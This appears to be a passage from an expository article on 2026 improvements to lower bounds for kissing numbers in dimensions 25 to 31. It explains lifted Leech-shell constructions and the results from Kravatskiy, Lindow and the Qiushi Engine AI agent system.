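The construction is easier to follow with sphere centres than with unit vectors. The centres lie at distance 2 from the origin, so two spheres do not overlap when the inner product of their centres is at most 2. The shell then consists of the lattice vectors of squared length 4.

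Any lattice vector v of squared length 6 has an inner product between −3 and 3 with every shell vector, and the inner product is −3 for exactly 552 shell vectors u. For each of these, u + v has squared length 4 + 6 − 6 = 4, so it is also in the shell.

Some of the 552 vectors touch one another, so they cannot form a lifted subset of the usual kind. Moving each one slightly towards its partner u + v solves this problem. Replace u by the head u + tv, where t = (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.211. The head has squared length

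4 − 6t + 6t² = 3,

so a vector with this head and 1 or −1 as its last coordinate has squared length 4. The inner product of two different heads is ⟨u, u′⟩ − 6t + 6t² = ⟨u, u′⟩ − 1. Moving all the vectors in the same direction therefore lowers every inner product by 1, which makes up for the 1 that lifting to the same height adds.

| Pair of vectors | Largest inner product |
|---|---|
| Different heads, same side | (2 − 1) + 1 = 2 |
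| Different heads, opposite sides | (2 − 1) − 1 = 0 |
| Two copies of the same head | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| A lifted vector and an unlifted one | 2 |
| A lifted vector and the nearer pole | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The fourth case works because the head lies on the line segment from u to u + v. Every unlifted vector except u + v has an inner product of at most 2 with both ends of the segment, and therefore with every point between them. The inner product of u + v with the head is 1 + 3t, or about 1.63, which is also below 2.

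Besides the poles, there is room for a third extra sphere, centred at −2v/√6 in the original 24 dimensions. Only the 552 removed vectors would have overlapped it. This block alone thus gives

196,560 − 552 + 2 × 552 + 3 = 197,115

spheres, already 57 more than Takhanov and Yun's total. Kravatskiy's configuration has another 464 heads, for 1,016 in all. Each one replaces a shell vector with two lifted vectors and so adds one sphere, which brings the total to 196,560 + 1,016 + 3 = 197,579.

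The configuration uses the height of 1/2 and the two poles, as Takhanov and Yun's does, but it uses none of PackingStar's subsets. Removing the part of each vector in the block of 552 that points along v leaves the 552-vector code in dimension 23, which contains the 352 vectors behind PackingStar's new bound for K(22, 1/5).

### A moving layer of 552 spheres

Yang and colleagues' system, Qiushi Engine, found one more sphere in dimension 25. Qiushi Engine is a team of AI agents that plans its own research, runs computations and writes proofs. Zhao Guangli (2026) reported in China Science Daily (*浙江大学联合阿里云发起国内首个AI自主科研挑战*) that Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud ran it on kissing numbers for 72 hours, starting on 22 September.

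The resulting paper is dated 25 September, three days later. But its references show that the team had accessed PackingStar's data by 14 September, so some of the work may have been done before the 72 hours began.

The new sphere has its centre at Q = (v/√2, −1), below the original 24 dimensions. The 552 partners u + v are still in the configuration. Each has an inner product of 3 with v, and therefore of 3/√2, or about 2.12, with Q, so their spheres all overlap the new one by the same amount.

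Qiushi Engine rotates all 552 vectors in the layer together by about 5.3 degrees, away from Q, in the plane that contains v and the new dimension. Their inner products with one another stay the same, and their inner product with Q falls to exactly 2, so the new sphere touches all 552. The rotated vectors also stay far enough from the unlifted vectors, because the part of each one in the original 24 dimensions is still on the line segment from u to u + v and the earlier argument applies.

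Because the layer rotates in one plane, its position is a point on a circle. Each fixed sphere can rule out part of the circle. A program looking for a permitted position therefore needs to test only the ends of these parts, plus one other point in case no part is ruled out.

Two of the lifted spheres still have to be moved, because one overlaps the new sphere and the other overlaps the moved layer. Qiushi Engine found new positions for both, and the resulting configuration has 197,580 spheres. Yang and colleagues prove that moving this layer to make room for Q always requires changing at least two of the lifted spheres.

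The identities above settle most of the pairs. For the rest, the team used interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a range guaranteed to contain its exact value instead of by a rounded value.

### Labelled lifting

The older lifting construction sends a whole subset of the shell to every direction in a triangle or an opposite pair. Yang and colleagues describe a more general version, which they call labelled lifting. Each label stands for a possible component in the new dimensions, and each shell vector can take any number of labels. A vector leaves the shell once, however many labels it takes, and comes back once for each label. The total is therefore

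196,560 − (vectors used) + (labels assigned) + (auxiliary spheres).

Two copies with different labels must satisfy the kissing condition, and so must different vectors with the same label. If all the components in the new dimensions have length h, these conditions work against each other. A larger h separates the copies of one vector but brings different vectors with the same label closer together. These are the lowest heights that allow two, three and four copies:

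| Copies of each vector | h² | New dimensions needed | Largest cosine between different vectors with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 | 1/5 |

The first row is the construction with both poles, and the second is the triangle lifting of 2011. The third is of little use in the Leech shell, where any cosine that is at most 1/5 is also at most 0. At most 48 vectors in 24 dimensions can have pairwise cosines of at most 0, so such a set adds at most 3 × 48 = 144 spheres. By comparison, a subset of 496 vectors on one triangle adds 992 spheres.

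In dimension 27, placing sets of at most 496 shell vectors on the twelve directions of the cuboctahedron, at the usual height, gives at most 200,540 spheres. Exceeding this bound requires larger sets, heads outside the shell, or a second set of labels at another height. The next record used heads outside the shell and a second height.

### Two layers in dimension 27

A GitHub contributor named Lindow reached 201,566 spheres in dimension 27. The contribution's title describes it as a "jointly re-optimised" two-layer configuration, so an earlier version existed.

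The first layer has 2,258 heads divided among the four triangles of the cuboctahedron. On the scale where centres are at distance 2, each head has squared length 8/3 and comes with three components in the new dimensions, one for each corner of its triangle. There are two kinds of head:

- 2,090 have the form u + v/3, where u is a shell vector and v is a lattice vector of squared length 6 with ⟨u, v⟩ = −3. Each one replaces u.
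- 168 have the form 2v/3, where v again has squared length 6. Their inner product with a shell vector is at most (2/3) × 3 = 2, so they fit without removing anything.

The first kind uses the same idea as Kravatskiy's configuration in dimension 25, but moves u a third of the way towards u + v. Two heads with the same v have an inner product of ⟨u, u′⟩ − 4/3, which is at most 2/3. Sharing a corner of the triangle adds 4/3, for a total of 2. One triangle could therefore carry a whole block of 552 vectors, while PackingStar's subsets have only 496. Lindow's heads come from several different v, and there are about 564 per triangle on average. With the twelve auxiliary spheres, the first layer gives

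196,560 − 2,090 + 3 × 2,258 + 12 = 201,256.

The second layer lifts additional shell vectors at the lower height. It replaces each such vector u with two vectors, (√3 u/2, e) and (√3 u/2, −e), where e is a unit vector along one of the three new axes. Each replacement increases the number of spheres by one.

A shell vector is eligible for the second layer only if it is far enough from every head in the first. Two eligible vectors that touch can use different axes but not the same one, so choosing the second layer is a colouring problem with three colours, one for each axis. The aim is to colour as many eligible vectors as possible without giving two touching vectors the same colour.

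Lindow's second layer has 310 vectors. Qiushi Engine kept Lindow's first layer but reselected the second layer and its axes. The new second layer has 311 vectors, with 105 on one axis and 103 on each of the other two, which raises the bound to 201,567.

Both configurations have twelve auxiliary spheres, as PackingStar's does. The lifting directions come from the 2011 construction, and neither configuration uses a subset of 496 vectors.

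### The standings in December 2026

By December 2026, the lower bounds were at least as high as those in the last columns of this table.

| Dimension | Kallal and colleagues, 2016 | Ma and colleagues, 2025 | September 2026 | Author of the September bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 197,580 | Yang and colleagues |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 198,552 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 201,567 | Yang and colleagues |
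| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 204,522 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 209,497 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 220,442 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 238,354 | Takhanov and Yun |

In dimension 25, the number of spheres beyond the 196,560 of the Leech shell more than doubled, from 496 in PackingStar's configuration to 1,020. In dimension 27, it rose from 3,484 to 5,007.

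The current bounds in dimensions 25 and 27 come from an AI system, which added only one sphere in each to the previous values published by Kravatskiy and Lindow. Yang and colleagues do not say how much either relied on AI. Takhanov and Yun obtained their bounds by hand calculation and numerical optimisation, starting from configurations that PackingStar found.

The value for dimension 26 is almost certainly out of date, because Lindow's first layer gives a larger configuration there. In dimension 27, the layer's heads on the four triangles add 3 × 2,258 − 2,090 = 4,684 spheres to the shell. The best two triangles must contribute at least half of these, or 2,342.

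In dimension 26, the two triangles of lifting directions can carry the heads from the best two triangles in dimension 27, because directions in different triangles are still at least 60 degrees apart. The shell vectors that only the discarded heads had replaced can go back. Six auxiliary spheres also fit, so the total is at least

196,560 + 2,342 + 6 = 198,908,

which is 356 more than Takhanov and Yun's bound. Yang and colleagues had all the data for this configuration but did not list dimension 26 among their new bounds. A likely reason is that the public record was already at least as high.

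The values for dimensions 28 to 31 may be out of date for similar reasons. Kravatskiy's repository covers dimensions 18 to 96, and Yang and colleagues list no new bounds in these four dimensions either. Lindow's four groups of heads do not show whether the values are out of date, because dimensions 28 to 31 have between 8 and 42 triangles to fill. Heads on different triangles must also have an inner product of at most 4/3, which is harder to arrange with more triangles.

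Cohn soon added Qiushi Engine's results above dimension 31 to his table. According to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39*, several of these bounds were the table's current values on 22 October.

### Other dimensions below 32

Several older records were also broken in 2026. In dimension 11, AI agents sharing their solutions on EinsteinArena raised the bound from 593 to 604. In dimension 12, Takhanov, Zhenisbek Assylbekov and Yun raised it from 840 to 841, the first improvement since 1971. Kamenetsky still listed both bounds as records in November. In dimension 19, Ho reached 11,948 by using 1,280 vectors in place of the 1,024 that Cohn and Li had added. According to MathWorld, A. M. Kolosov later proved, with help from AI, that the 4,096-word code Ho used contains no larger set of suitable vectors. The proof does not limit other constructions, and a repository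 by Felpix Studios has since given 12,460 in dimension 19 and 31,560 in dimension 21. Kravatskiy's repository gives 8,358 in dimension 18, 704 more than Cohn and Li's bound.
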